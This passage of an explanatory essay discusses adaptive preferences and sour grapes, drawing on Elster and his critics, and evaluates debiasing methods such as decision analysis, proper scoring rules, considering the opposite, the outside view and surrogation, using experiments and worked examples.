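The fox in the fable may believe something false about the grapes, may have lost its taste for them, or may want them as much as ever and be hiding its disappointment. Only in the first case is the fox mistaken about the world, and it could correct that mistake by tasting the grapes.

Suppose the licensing office turns down the woman with the venture, and she then says that running the business would have made her miserable. Her remark could have the same three causes.

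| What has changed | What she believes about running the business | What she would choose if the office relented |
|---|---|---|
| Her belief | That it would mean misery, against the evidence | The job, until someone corrects her |
| Her taste | What the evidence supports | The job, even when fully informed |
| Only what she says | What the evidence supports | The venture |

The practice-test experiments mostly point to a changed belief. To tell the other two cases apart, researchers would have to record her choice while the licence is still out of reach, for instance by having her sign a private commitment that takes effect if the office changes its mind. If they waited until the office changed its mind, the new offer might revive a taste she had really lost, and she would look like someone who had been hiding it all along.

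People can also hide an unchanged taste from themselves. Breakey (2010), in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, describes someone who works up scorn for a lover or a promotion she can't have and dwells on its defects whenever she thinks of it. She still wants it, and easily drops the scorn if it becomes available. Breakey thinks this explains many of the cases that Elster calls adaptive preferences.

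Elster separates a false belief from a changed taste. A man who misses a promotion may decide that his superiors fear his ability, which is a comforting belief about the facts, or that the top job isn't worth having, which is a new preference. By this standard, the fox is a poor example of an adaptive preference, at least in La Fontaine's French version, where it wrongly thinks the grapes are too green. Elster quotes the economist Serge-Christophe Kolm's remark that the fox would be a good Buddhist if it had not found peace through an illusion about the grapes. A Buddhist tries to see through the desire instead.

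### Changes behind one's back

In his 1982 essay *Sour grapes – utilitarianism and the genesis of wants*, Elster argues that some wants adapt to circumstances in a way that undermines a person's autonomy. It is hard to live with many wants that one can't satisfy, and the strain can change those wants without the person noticing, or "behind my back", as Elster puts it. He compares this process to the reduction of cognitive dissonance and attributes it to a drive, because nobody decides to do it.

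Elster contrasts this with character planning, in which a person sees that she is frustrated, understands why and sets out to change what she wants. Stoics, Buddhists and followers of Spinoza all recommend some version of it. Elster uses "adaptive preference" only for wants that changed without the person noticing, whereas many of his critics use it for any want a person has fitted to her options, including wants she changed deliberately.

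Adaptive preference formation usually lowers the value of what a person can't have, often more than it needs to, while character planning aims to raise the value of what she can have. If the woman with the venture comes to value success at 5 instead of 100, she stops regretting that she can't have it, but her job is still worth only 10 to her. If she learns to enjoy the free evenings that the job allows, the job may come to be worth 20. Both changes relieve her frustration, but only the second makes her life better by her own standards.

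In the preface to his 1983 book, Elster admits that he had been too enthusiastic about people's power to choose their own character through character planning. People can't bring about some states of mind by aiming at them directly. An insomniac who tries hard to fall asleep stays awake, and nobody becomes spontaneous by trying. A person may be able to take up gardening, but not simply decide to stop minding that she can't climb.

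### Telling adaptation from learning

A change of preference with a good cause, such as learning, can look just like adaptation. Elster discusses a farm labourer who doesn't want to move to the city, moves anyway and then prefers it. He may have learned what city life is like, or he may have resigned himself to it. Elster suggests asking what would happen if he moved back. If his old preference for the country returned just because he was living there again, his preference for the city was adaptation. If he went on preferring the city, he had probably learned something. Elster concedes that the test isn't perfect, because preferences caused by addiction are also hard to reverse.

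Elster also distinguishes adaptation from manipulation. The political theorist Steven Lukes had argued that the greatest power is the power to shape what other people want. Elster agrees that rulers benefit when their subjects are content with little, but doubts that rulers can produce this contentment at will. He thinks subjects come to want less because constant frustration would be unbearable.

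He offers two further tests. One is freedom to do otherwise: if a woman wants to stay in her village, and knows that she is free to stay and free to leave, then her wish to stay can't be the result of having no alternative. (It may still have other bad causes.) The other, which he proposes only tentatively, looks for reversals. Let P₁ mean "is preferred to" when a person faces one set of options, and P₂ the same when she faces another. Her preferences pass if there are no two things x and y for which

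x P₁ y and y P₂ x

A person adapting her wants can rationally become indifferent between options she used to rank, or come to prefer one of two options she was indifferent between, but she cannot rationally reverse a preference. If the fox preferred raspberries to strawberries, giving up on the grapes gives it no reason to start preferring strawberries.

In Elster's grimmer example, a free man would rather be a prisoner in a concentration camp than a guard, but once inside, he would rather be a guard than either a prisoner or a free man. The limited choice has reversed his ranking of options he could always compare. The test can't settle every case, though, since learning something might also lead the labourer to reverse a ranking.

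### The challenge to utilitarianism

Utilitarians judge a policy by the total welfare it produces, and many measure welfare by how far people get what they want. Elster points out that, on this measure, excluding the fox from grapes it thinks are sour causes no loss of welfare. But the fox thinks they are sour only because it can't have them, so its opinion can hardly justify excluding it.

A utilitarian who counts pleasure has an easy answer, because the fox would have enjoyed the grapes whatever it said about them. Elster's larger example, the Industrial Revolution in Britain, is harder to answer. He imagines three states of society: life before industry, early industrial life, and a later state in which more people share the benefits. People's wants grow between the first state and the second. The numbers below illustrate his assumptions.

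| Total welfare, judged by | Before industry | Early industry | Widely shared industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wants people had before industry | 10 | 8 | 7 |
| The wants people had in early industry | 3 | 6 | 9 |

Before industry, people live in the best possible state for them, and their welfare is 10. In early industry, their welfare is only 6. They would hate to go back, which they now rate at 3, and they long for more, which they rate at 9. They are worse off than before, although they now prefer what they have to what they left.

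A utilitarian who looks only at rankings cannot say which life is better, because people prefer the old life before their wants change and the new one afterwards. One who can add up welfare must recommend staying put, since staying gives a welfare of 10 and moving gives 6. Elster finds this unacceptable. People who had never thought of a better life have become able to want one, and he thinks such a gain in autonomy must sometimes outweigh a loss of satisfaction. Otherwise, he says, society could solve its problems by "issuing vast doses of tranquillisers".

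Elster's argument depends on where the discontent comes from. A study of American soldiers found more frustration about promotion in the services where promotion was more common. The sociologist Robert Merton attributed this to excessive hopes, while Elster suggests that the soldiers may have been released from adaptive preferences and begun to want promotion in earnest. A utilitarian can dismiss frustration that rests on unrealistic hopes, but not frustration that comes from wanting more. Elster admits that his argument has a gap here because he can't neatly separate the two. People who want to rise will overrate their chances, and people who overrate their chances will want to rise all the more.

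The example also depends on the reader sharing his intuition. A committed utilitarian could accept that the old life was better and add that nobody can now return to it. But whose wants to count is still a practical question. *Endogenous preferences, environmental economics, and welfare* (2026) takes it up for large-scale interventions, where the policy may change the preferences economists would use to judge it. If a government lets a forest disappear, a survey fifty years later of people who never walked in it may find that hardly anyone misses it.

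### Causes that have to stay hidden

In *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, Colburn (2011) agrees with Elster that sour grapes undermines autonomy, but objects that Elster's explanation is circular. Elster never defines autonomy. He counts wants as autonomous if they remain after excluding those formed by faulty processes, such as sour grapes, so he can't then explain what is wrong with sour grapes by saying that it undermines autonomy.

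Colburn also thinks Elster fails to distinguish sour grapes from character planning. Being unconscious can't be the only thing wrong with sour grapes, because people don't consciously cultivate hunger or sleepiness either. It also isn't enough to say that character planning starts from a wish to have different wants. The philosopher Marilyn Friedman describes a woman who was raised to obey her husband. She hates washing the dishes and wishes she didn't have such disobedient feelings. If she suppresses the hatred, she fulfills that wish, but she hardly seems more autonomous.

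Colburn defines autonomy as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living by that decision. It is undermined by covert influences, which are those that could not still explain a preference once the person knew about them. Suppose a cinema flashes advertisements for ice cream too briefly for anyone to notice, and people come out wanting some. They think they want it for its taste. Anyone who learns about the advertisements must either find another reason for wanting ice cream or regard the desire as an intrusion.

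Colburn argues that the fox is in the same position, because it can't go on believing that the grapes are sour while knowing that it believes this only because they hang too high. A character planner, by contrast, knows why she is changing. She could even hire someone to alter her wants by hidden methods, since that decision would be her own.

This argument works better for beliefs than for tastes. Nobody can hold a belief while admitting they have no evidence for it, but a man can admit that he probably doesn't care for opera because his family could never afford it, and still not care for it. If his indifference survives the discovery, its cause didn't have to stay hidden. Colburn would then have to count many tastes that adapted unnoticed as harmless, although he says adaptive preference formation is always covert. His account explains very well what is wrong with a fox that misjudges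 the grapes, but less well what is wrong with one that stops liking them.

### The test of endorsement

Other philosophers doubt that adapting to one's circumstances is usually a fault. *Autonomy, Adaptation, and Rationality* (1999) rejects Elster's view that such adaptation conflicts with autonomy and reason. Donald Bruckner, whose argument Breakey discusses, proposes that an adaptive preference is rational if the person would endorse it after examining it, whatever its origin. If the man who doesn't care for opera would be content with his indifference after thinking about it, his indifference is rational by this test.

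Breakey supports this with the case of Amy, whose parents forced her to practise tennis relentlessly as a child because they hoped to make a fortune from her. As an adult, she is free of them and loves the game. Her preference has a bad history, but banning her from playing for that reason would only harm her again.

He also gives reasons for adapting, which he takes from the Stoics and Epicureans. Someone who wants what she can't get will be disappointed, and fears the disappointment beforehand. Wanting can itself be unpleasant, like an itch, and hopelessly pursuing one thing uses up time she needs for others. A child who gives up wishing to fly has adapted and is better off for it. Breakey adds that much ordinary adaptation falls somewhere between a Stoic training programme and a blind process. People burn old photographs or tell themselves to grow up, and they know roughly what they are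 doing.

Von Weizsäcker argues that adapting can also protect people from exploitation. People with the opposite tendency always want what they are short of. In an example Elster uses, such a person starts with half a unit of one good and one and a half units of another, say bread and wine. A trader offers her a series of exchanges.

| | Bread | Wine |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| After the first exchange | 0.75 | 0.50 |
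| After the second | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| After the third | 0.375 | 0.25 |

Each exchange gives her more of whatever she has least of, so she accepts them all and ends up with less of both. Someone who clings to what she has most of would refuse every exchange. But if she started in the last row, the same habit would keep her there, because each trade leading back to the first row would take away some of the good she had more of.

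Bruckner's test works less well for people in bad positions. Friedman's obedient wife might examine her obedience and approve of it, because her upbringing also gave her the standards by which she judges it. Bruckner accepts that not just any reflection will do, since people can also endorse preferences that contradict each other. But if the test required full information about every alternative, nobody would pass it. The test is a good reason to leave Amy and the opera-hater alone, but it is little help when deprivation has shaped a person's standards as well as their preferences.

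### Preferences that no longer fit a person's reasons

In *Sour grapes and character planning*, Luc Bovens (1992) argues that sour grapes leaves a person with a preference that does not fit their other attitudes, whereas character planning leaves them with a coherent set of preferences. Suppose the woman wanted the venture because she values independence at work, but after the refusal she says that she prefers the safe job. If she still ranks independence first whenever she compares other careers, her own reasons do not support her new preference. If she has come to care more about security in general, and would choose accordingly elsewhere, her preferences are coherent again.

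However, a person can make her preferences coherent by distorting more of them. Zimmerman (2003), in *Sour Grapes, Self-Abnegation and Character Building*, argues that people can undermine their own autonomy through sour grapes, just as others can undermine it by conditioning them. One of his examples is a fox that makes its preferences coherent by convincing itself that all grapes of the same colour as those it cannot reach are sour, which leaves it more deluded than before.

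Eftekhari (2020), in *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences*, avoids this problem by looking at why the reasons changed. A man choosing a car ranks fuel economy above an elegant interior because he has a long drive to work. He then learns he can't get the economical car. That is a good reason to buy the elegant one, but not to decide that fuel economy matters less, because his drive is just as long. If he had moved closer to work, he could reasonably have ranked fuel economy lower.

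Of these proposals, Eftekhari's fits best with the separation rule, because it allows people to change what they pursue when their chances change, but not to change their estimate of an option's merits for that reason alone. It also gives people a practical check. If nothing in a person's life except the availability of the options has changed since she last ranked them, she should distrust the new ranking.

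Such a shift can also come from a change in the options being compared, without any wish to avoid disappointment. Jian (2025), in *Preference Ordering and the Epistemic Peril of Comparison*, draws on experiments in which comparing an option with others distorts people's judgment of it. For example, a flat may look spacious after a visit to a tiny one. If an option drops out of the comparison, the others may look better or worse for that reason alone, so a preference that no longer fits a person's reasons isn't proof of sour grapes.

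### Preferences formed under deprivation

Dorsey (2018) argues in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* that some adaptive preferences are bad, but never because they are adaptive. If a girl has learned not to want schooling because her village has no school, her indifference harms her because schooling would be good for her. It would harm her just as much if she had been born indifferent.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), describes women in a dry region of Andhra Pradesh, India, who were severely malnourished and had no reliable supply of clean water. Before a government programme reached them, they did not protest or think of themselves as malnourished. Afterwards they were much less content, and demanded clean water, electricity and visits from a health worker. Nussbaum concludes that governments should judge how well people are doing by whether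 they can live in good health, get an education and have some control over their lives, not by how satisfied they are.

It is not clear that the women in this case had adapted their wants. They had a false belief about their health, and the programme corrected it. Nobody observed them wanting clean water and then giving up the wish. Elster's test for adaptation would also require them to become content with dirty water again if the programme ended, which is hard to imagine. But Nussbaum's conclusion doesn't depend on how the women came to be content, because they needed clean water whether or not they wanted it. To that extent, the example supports Dorsey.

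Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), does consider how a preference was formed. She thinks a preference calls for intervention if it conflicts with the person's basic flourishing, was formed in circumstances that don't favour flourishing, and would probably change in better ones. The preferences of the women in Andhra Pradesh meet all three conditions. The third condition also turns a moral judgment into a prediction, which aid workers can test by improving people's circumstances and seeing what they then want.

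Khader warns against assuming that women in such conditions don't respect themselves. A woman may give up schooling or food because she depends on her family's goodwill and has no better bargain available. In that case she needs better options rather than better preferences. Eftekhari notes Khader's observation that women who seem to think themselves inferior often show a clear sense of their own worth when they compare themselves with their peers. An outsider who sees only what these women settle for can easily mistake a forced compromise for a change in what they want.

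Dorsey is right that adaptation doesn't by itself make a preference bad for the person who has it. Adapting can still be a fault in reasoning, as in the case of the man with the long drive, and it can keep someone from a goal that has become attainable again.

By then, though, she may have changed so much that the goal really would be wrong for her. Terlazzo (2018), in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, argues that the same adaptive preference can be bad for a person from the standpoint of one time in her life and good from that of another, because some experiences change what people value. Ten years into the safe job, the woman may have friends, habits and ambitions that depend on it. If the office then offered her the licence, refusing it could be a loss by the standards she had when she first applied but the right choice by the standards she has now.

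## Methods for one person making a judgment

Learning about wishful thinking does not protect people from it. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports that telling negotiators about the bias left them as biased as before. They expected their opponents to show it but seemed to think they themselves were immune. A useful method therefore has to change what a person does, such as the order in which she considers things, what she writes down or whom she asks.

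### Decision analysis

Decision analysis means working through the expected-utility rule on paper. It guards against both wishful thinking and sour grapes, because a person has to write down her probabilities and her utilities separately. There are four steps:

1. List the options and the outcomes that each could lead to.
2. Score how good each outcome would be if it happened, ignoring its chances.
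3. Estimate the probability of each outcome from the evidence, ignoring the scores.
4. Multiply each probability by its score and add up the results for each option.

The multiplication comes last because someone who can see the totals can adjust her inputs until her favourite option wins. The woman with the venture would only have to raise her estimate from 0.35 to 0.36, a change she would hardly notice making.

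The steps are hard to keep separate in her case, because scoring the safe job by the lottery method gives her the break-even probability of 0.357. She then starts step 3 knowing which estimate would give her the result she wants. She could ask someone who has not seen her scores to estimate the probability. She could also split the estimate into parts, for instance a 0.7 chance that the office rules this year and a 0.5 chance that a ruling this year would be favourable, which gives 0.35. Splitting makes it harder to adjust the total towards the result she wants, but it can also compound small errors. If hope raises each part by 10%, the product is 0.42, which is about 20% too high.

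The closest thing to a test of decision analysis is a 2018 experiment by Mark Schweizer, summarised in Spamann (2020), *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*. People who had taken one side in a dispute separately estimated each input to Bayes' rule, and Schweizer then showed them the result of the calculation. This removed the bias towards their own side. The participants were not lawyers and the question was not a legal one. The experiment also covered only probabilities, so decision analysis as a whole remains untested as a way to prevent wishful thinking or sour grapes.

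### Paying for an honest probability

A person may report a different probability from the one she believes. Scoring rules deal with this by paying a forecaster according to her report and what then happens. A rule is proper if she does best by reporting her real belief. Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, give the example of an investor who pays an analyst to forecast whether a project will succeed. The analyst reports a probability r and receives

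100 × [1 − (r − x)²]

where x is 1 if the project succeeds and 0 if it fails. This is the quadratic scoring rule. The analyst starts with 100 and loses more the further her report was from what happened.

Suppose she believes that the chance of success is p. With probability p she loses 100(1 − r)², and with probability 1 − p she loses 100r². Her expected loss is therefore 100 times

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p − 2pr + r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

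Her report doesn't affect the term p(1 − p). The term (r − p)² is zero if she reports p and positive if she reports anything else, so she gets the best expected score by reporting honestly. The table shows this for an analyst who believes the chance is 0.75.

| Report | Payment if the project succeeds | Payment if it fails | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| 0.75 | 93.75 | 43.75 | 81.25 |
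| 0.90 | 99 | 19 | 79 |
| 1.00 | 100 | 0 | 75 |

Without the squaring, she would do best to exaggerate. If she lost 100 times the plain distance between her report and the outcome, an honest report would earn her 62.5 on average and a report of 1.00 would earn her 75.

A proper scoring rule rewards honesty but does little to correct a sincere mistake. If the true chance is 0.35 and an analyst believes it is 0.45, reporting 0.45 looks best to her, and her error lowers her expected payment only from 77.25 to 76.25. Penalties this small make the weak effects of accuracy incentives on wishful thinking less surprising.

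A person can also use the rule without payment, by writing down her forecasts and scoring them later. If she records the outcomes she wanted separately from those she didn't, she may find that the ones she wanted happen less often than she predicted. This proposal has not been tested directly against wishful thinking. It suits people who make many similar forecasts, since someone who applies for only one licence won't have enough results to learn from.

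### When the forecaster has a stake

The proof that honest reports earn the most on average assumes that the forecaster cares only about her average payment. Liu and Saona point out that a cautious analyst may prefer to report 0.50 and collect a certain 75, because an honest report of 0.75 might earn her as little as 43.75. A less cautious analyst, whose utility is the square root of the payment, does best to report about 0.69. One remedy is to pay in chances of winning a single fixed prize, so that a score of 93.75 becomes a 93.75 per cent chance of the prize. Since she can then only win or not win, an honest report gives her the best chance of winning however cautious she is.

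This remedy fails if she also has a stake in the event itself. Suppose a payment is worth w times as much to her if the project succeeds as it is if the project fails. She now chooses r to minimise wp(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r², and her best report is

r = wp ÷ (wp + 1 − p)

This equals p only when w is 1. Suppose that she will receive an extra 100 if the project succeeds, and that her utility is again the square root of what she has in total. She needs the forecasting payment more if the project fails, so w is about 0.7. If she believes that the chance of success is 0.50, she does best to report 0.41, which insures her against failure. This is hedging. (Meteorologists use the word more broadly, for any gap between what a forecaster believes and what she issues, according to *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour* (2026).)

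Hedging can hide wishful thinking. If the same analyst has talked herself into a belief of 0.60 when the true chance is 0.50, she will report about 0.51 and look almost unbiased. A stake in the outcome can also push reports upwards. In an example from *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026), a forecaster expects her payment sooner if a player wins a series early, so she gives that outcome extra weight and overstates the player's chances. Tsakas (2021), in *Identification of misreported beliefs*, notes that Democrats and Republicans who give very different odds for an election may be showing support for their side, and that their real beliefs may be closer together.

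Armantier and Treich (2013), in *Eliciting Beliefs*, combined theory with an experiment and found that the beliefs people reported were distorted when the payments were larger, when they had a financial stake in the event, and when they could hedge with a separate bet. This is a reason for caution about any study that gives people a stake in an event and then pays them for their forecasts, including studies of wishful thinking.

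Tsakas proposes one extra question to detect misreporting. After a Democrat has forecast an election for a chance at a prize, the experimenter offers her a choice between two coin tosses. One toss gives her both the prize and a donation to the Democratic campaign, or neither. The other gives her exactly one of the two. If she picks the first toss, the prize must be worth more to her when her candidate is likelier to win, so she will have overstated his chances. If she picks the second, she will have understated his chances. Tsakas proves that this works for someone who maximises expected utility, but it shows only the direction of the misreport, and he reports no experiment.

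*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) shows how to design payments that cancel a forecaster's stake in the outcome, so that honesty is again her best policy. The person paying must know exactly what the stake is worth to the forecaster. Asking someone with no stake is usually simpler, and it removes both the motive to hedge and the desire that causes wishful thinking. The woman with the venture should therefore give more weight to an estimate from an accountant who gains nothing either way than to one from her future partners.

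### Reading the evidence before taking a side

If desire affects how people read evidence, a person who reads it before she knows which conclusion she wants should reach a fairer view. Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and Camerer tested this in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995). As Autor (2006) describes the design in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, pairs of participants read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000. One played the plaintiff and the other the defendant. They knew that a judge had read the same file and decided on an award, and each could earn a $1 bonus by guessing it to within $5,000. The award was $30,560.

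The two then had 30 minutes to settle out of court, with every $10,000 of the settlement worth $1 in real money. They made sealed offers every five minutes, and every failed round cost each side $5,000 in legal fees. If they did not settle, the judge's award applied.

In these experiments, plaintiffs predicted awards almost twice as large as defendants did, although both had read the same file and had a reason to predict accurately. Pairs with very different predictions were much more likely to end in a costly dispute. Other participants learned their roles only after reading the file and making their predictions, and they settled more often than those who knew their roles from the start. Learning their roles apparently did not undo the neutral view they had formed, as one would expect if it is easier for people to read evidence in a biased way than to bias an estimate they have already made.

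The effect may be small. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Pairs again settled less often when they knew their roles before reading, but the difference was much smaller than in the original, and a Bayesian analysis assigned most of the credibility to no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still call the replication a success, which seems generous. Their data do support the proposed mechanism, since the drop in settlements came entirely from participants giving more weight to the legal arguments that favoured their side.

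Spamann's experiment also shows how quickly a role affects judgment. Over six semesters, 391 law students took part in a mock Supreme Court case about insider trading, each randomly assigned to be a lawyer for one side or a judge. Most learned their roles only about 40 minutes before predicting the outcome. Half of the students who had represented the government predicted that it would win, compared with a fifth of those who had represented the defendant, and their probability estimates showed a similar difference. Students who learned their roles five days earlier were no more biased than the rest.

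These students had no money at stake, and Spamann cites evidence that such biases persist after people give up the role and any motive that came with it. Part of the bias may therefore come from having argued for one side rather than from wanting it to win. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* gives the example of an auditor who has just urged a client to keep her firm because she can help the client succeed. When she later has to judge whether the client's business is sound, her own arguments come to mind more easily than others. This explanation and wishful thinking both imply that people should make their estimate before arguing for a side.

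The method is limited because people often know which side they are on before they judge. A motorcyclist who has had an accident knows his side from the start, and lawyers usually hear about a case only once a client has hired them. But people can sometimes arrange not to know whom their judgment will affect. An employer who suspects that a friend's son has applied for a job can have a colleague remove the names before he reads the applications.

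### Considering the opposite

Someone who already knows which conclusion she wants can deliberately look for evidence against it. In an experiment that Babcock and colleagues reported in 1997, 98 business students in Chicago and Pennsylvania negotiated over the same motorcycle case, this time for points towards their grades. After reading the file, half of them read that people in disputes often fail to think about the weaknesses in their own case and are then surprised by the ruling. These students had to list the weaknesses in their own case. They kept the lists private, so their opponents gained no advantage.

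| | No list (26 pairs) | Listed own weaknesses (23 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's predicted award minus defendant's | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Rounds needed to settle | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| Legal fees | $27,308 | $13,478 |

The effect is large for an exercise that takes a few minutes, but it comes from only 49 pairs. The standard error on the $4,676 gap is about $6,100, so the remaining bias could be zero or well over $10,000. The instructions also told students that rulings are often worse than people expect, which might have led them to lower their expectations without considering weaknesses in their own case. The earlier finding that warnings alone do not help makes this less likely. A small gap also shows only that the two sides agreed, and both could have been wrong about the judge.

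A simple request to be fair seems not to work. Spamann showed some of his law students a message reminding them that they had been advocates and that he now wanted the opinion of "a neutral, sober observer". The gap between the two sides was 26 percentage points with the message and 31 without it. Chance could easily explain that difference, but the sample was too small to rule out a moderate benefit. Listing weaknesses makes people think of evidence they would otherwise neglect, which a reminder does not do.

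Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, argued that many errors of judgment arise because people do not think about possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs, a failing Francis Bacon had already noticed. They instructed people to consider the opposite when evaluating new evidence about social issues and when checking their impressions of someone's personality. According to Babcock and colleagues, the instructions removed the bias in both cases. Asher Koriat and his colleagues had found in 1980 that people were less overconfident after listing arguments against their own predictions. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that experts' estimates drifted less towards a number someone had suggested when the experts listed reasons why the number was wrong.

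Most of this evidence is about beliefs people already held or numbers suggested to them, not outcomes they wanted. The motorcycle case is the closest to wishful thinking. To apply the method, the woman with the venture would write down reasons the office might refuse her before she settles on an estimate. If she is a pessimist, she would write down reasons it might agree.

### Starting from how often similar cases succeed

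Another defence against wishful thinking is to begin with the success rate of similar cases, which doesn't depend on what the forecaster wants. Psychologists call this taking the outside view. Suppose 25 of the last 100 firms like the woman's got a licence. She starts with an estimate of 0.25 and changes it only as far as her own evidence justifies. If the office has sent her an encouraging letter, she should ask how many of those firms received one. If 20 of the 25 successful firms and 30 of the 75 unsuccessful ones did, then 20 of the 50 firms with letters got a licence, and her estimate should be 0.40.

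For example, according to Disputing's *Addressing Impasse by Helping the Parties Value the Case*, the researcher Randall Kiser found that 61 per cent of plaintiffs and 24 per cent of defendants who turned down a settlement did worse at trial. Those plaintiffs did not necessarily make a mistake, because someone who refuses $40,000 for a 39 per cent chance of $110,000 can expect $42,900 on average, though she will usually regret it. But a plaintiff who feels 80 per cent sure of beating an offer should start from 39 per cent and ask what makes her case so different.

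The outside view has not been directly tested as a personal remedy for wishful thinking, and it may not be enough by itself for two reasons. First, the person has to decide which cases count as similar. The woman might leave out firms whose founders were less experienced than she is until the success rate looks better, so she should choose the group before she looks up its record. Second, people can see the relevant statistics and still predict what they want, as baseball fans did in an experiment by Russo and Corbin.

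### Making the prediction first

Russo and Corbin (2016), in *Not by desire alone*, suspected that wishful thinking comes partly from people wanting their beliefs and preferences to agree. A fan who has just said that he wants his team to win may raise his forecast to match. If he has to make the forecast first, while looking at the facts about the game, the same desire for consistency might lead him to fit his forecast to the facts.

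A study in August and September 2014 showed 708 American baseball fans eight upcoming games each, one of which involved the fan's favourite team, along with the teams' records, the starting pitchers and the venue. For each game, fans named the team they wanted to win and the team they believed would win, and rated their confidence in the prediction from 50 to 100. Some fans gave their preference first, and others gave their prediction first.

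Halfway through, some fans spent three minutes on a puzzle designed to strengthen their wish for consistency. It asked why people today reject the prejudices of a century ago as false in themselves, although people have hardly changed. The other fans got an easier version without the contradiction. Russo and Corbin measured the bias as the difference between the chance a fan gave his favourite team and the average chance from four statistical models.

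| Puzzle | Question asked first | Fans | Average overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None or easy | Preference | 271 | 14.6 points |
| None or easy | Prediction | 272 | 15.5 points |
| Contradictory | Preference | 87 | 18.6 points |
| Contradictory | Prediction | 78 | 6.2 points |

Asking fans for their prediction before their preference made no difference by itself. Doing this and also giving them the puzzle cut the bias by more than half, but the puzzle made the bias slightly worse when fans gave their preference first. The fans did not care less about their team, so the bias seems to have shrunk because their forecasts moved closer to the facts.

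The evidence for the improvement comes from 78 people, and by chance the fans of each team were unevenly split across the groups. Yankees fans were very optimistic and Rangers fans were pessimistic, and the group that improved had two Yankees fans and five Rangers fans, compared with 33 and 7 in the control group for the same game. Russo and Corbin adjusted for this and still found the improvement. The answer scale may also have inflated the bias in every group, because a fan who picked his own team on a hunch had to give it at least a 50 per cent chance, and hunches favour what people want more than probability estimates do. The result needs independent replication. Until then, the practical lesson is mostly negative, because "predict first" is easy advice to follow but did nothing without the puzzle.

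### Recording why a goal matters

Methods against sour grapes have had far fewer tests. The simplest is to write down what a goal is worth, and why, before learning how likely it is. Kay and colleagues found that valuations shift with the odds, so a record made afterwards may already be distorted. The woman with the venture would write that success is worth 100 to her, mainly because she wants independence at work. If the office then turns down several similar firms and she now values success at 75, she can reread her note and ask whether anything except the odds has changed.

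Nobody appears to have tested this proposal. People rarely know nothing about their chances when they first take an interest in a goal, so even an early record may be too late. The record should also not bind her, since she may have learned something about the business that justifies the lower figure. Recording a strong wish could also encourage wishful thinking, since the fans who stated their preference first and had a heightened wish for consistency were the most biased. She therefore has another reason to get her probability from someone who does not share her wishes.

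A second proposal is to ask how much one would want the goal if it were certain. The question is meant to keep the odds out of the valuation, and step 2 of decision analysis depends on people being able to answer it. But in the practice-test experiments that Pedersen summarises, people who had done badly undervalued a top score even when they imagined already having it. Nobody told them to set their chances aside, so a more explicit question might work better, but this has not been tested.

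### Asking people who got there

People who cannot imagine success accurately can ask someone who has experienced it, a method the psychologist Daniel Gilbert calls surrogation. A summary of his research in Grantome, a database of research grants, traces the idea to the essayist François de La Rochefoucauld, who advised people to examine how happy the owners of a thing are before setting their hearts on it. According to the same summary, attempts to improve people's imagination had mostly been disappointing.

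Gilbert et al. (2009), in *The surprising power of neighborly advice*, tested surrogation on speed dates. Before a five-minute date, each woman predicted how much she would enjoy it. According to Time, some women saw the man's photograph and a short profile with his age, height, home town and favourite film, book and food. Others saw only another woman's rating, from 1 to 100, of a date with him. The women who saw only the rating predicted their own enjoyment more accurately. The experiment used only 25 women's forecasts, but a second one, in which 88 students predicted how they would feel about a peer's evaluation of them, gave the same result. Most participants still believed that the profile would be more useful.

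Outside the laboratory, people usually know something about an event and how others felt about it. In *My Imagination vs. Your Feelings*, Walsh and Ayton (2009) studied how people use both kinds of information. In the first of five studies, 591 people imagined having a chronic illness and predicted how happy they would be a year later, on a scale from 1 to 9. One group read a description of kidney disease and its treatment. Another read only that ten people with the condition rated their happiness at 6.5 on average. The third group read both.

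People who read only the patients' rating gave the most cheerful forecasts, those who read only the description gave the gloomiest, and those who read both fell in between. Even those who read only the rating predicted that they would be less happy than the patients, apparently because they thought they were different from others. Making the group of patients larger or smaller did not change this. Walsh and Ayton could not check the forecasts against what their participants would have felt, since none of them had the disease, so they used the patients' average as the best available guide.

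Surrogation targets the mistaken forecasts of happiness that cause some sour grapes, but none of these studies tested it on people who had failed at something or faced poor odds. Walsh and Ayton's participants were too gloomy about a bad event, whereas people with sour grapes expect too little from a good one. To use the method, the woman with the venture would ask several licence holders how satisfied they are before hearing details about their businesses, and use the average as her forecast unless she has a specific reason to differ. She should include people who have since given up their licences, because those who kept theirs chose to, and people tend to think better of what they have chosen.

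## Institutions that separate fact-finding from evaluation

In 1974 the Denver police wanted to replace their round-nosed handgun bullet with a hollow-point one, which expands when it hits a body. They argued that the old bullet often failed to stop an attacker. The American Civil Liberties Union and other groups objected that hollow points caused worse wounds. Both sides brought in ballistics experts, who disagreed about which bullet the city should use. The city council had to choose between them without being able to check their claims.

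The psychologists Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman helped end the dispute, as they describe in *Science, Values, and Human Judgment* (1976). They thought people were asking the experts the wrong question. Ballistics can establish what a bullet does to a body, but not how to weigh a worse wound against a better chance of stopping an attacker. Hammond and Adelman therefore gave the two questions to different people.

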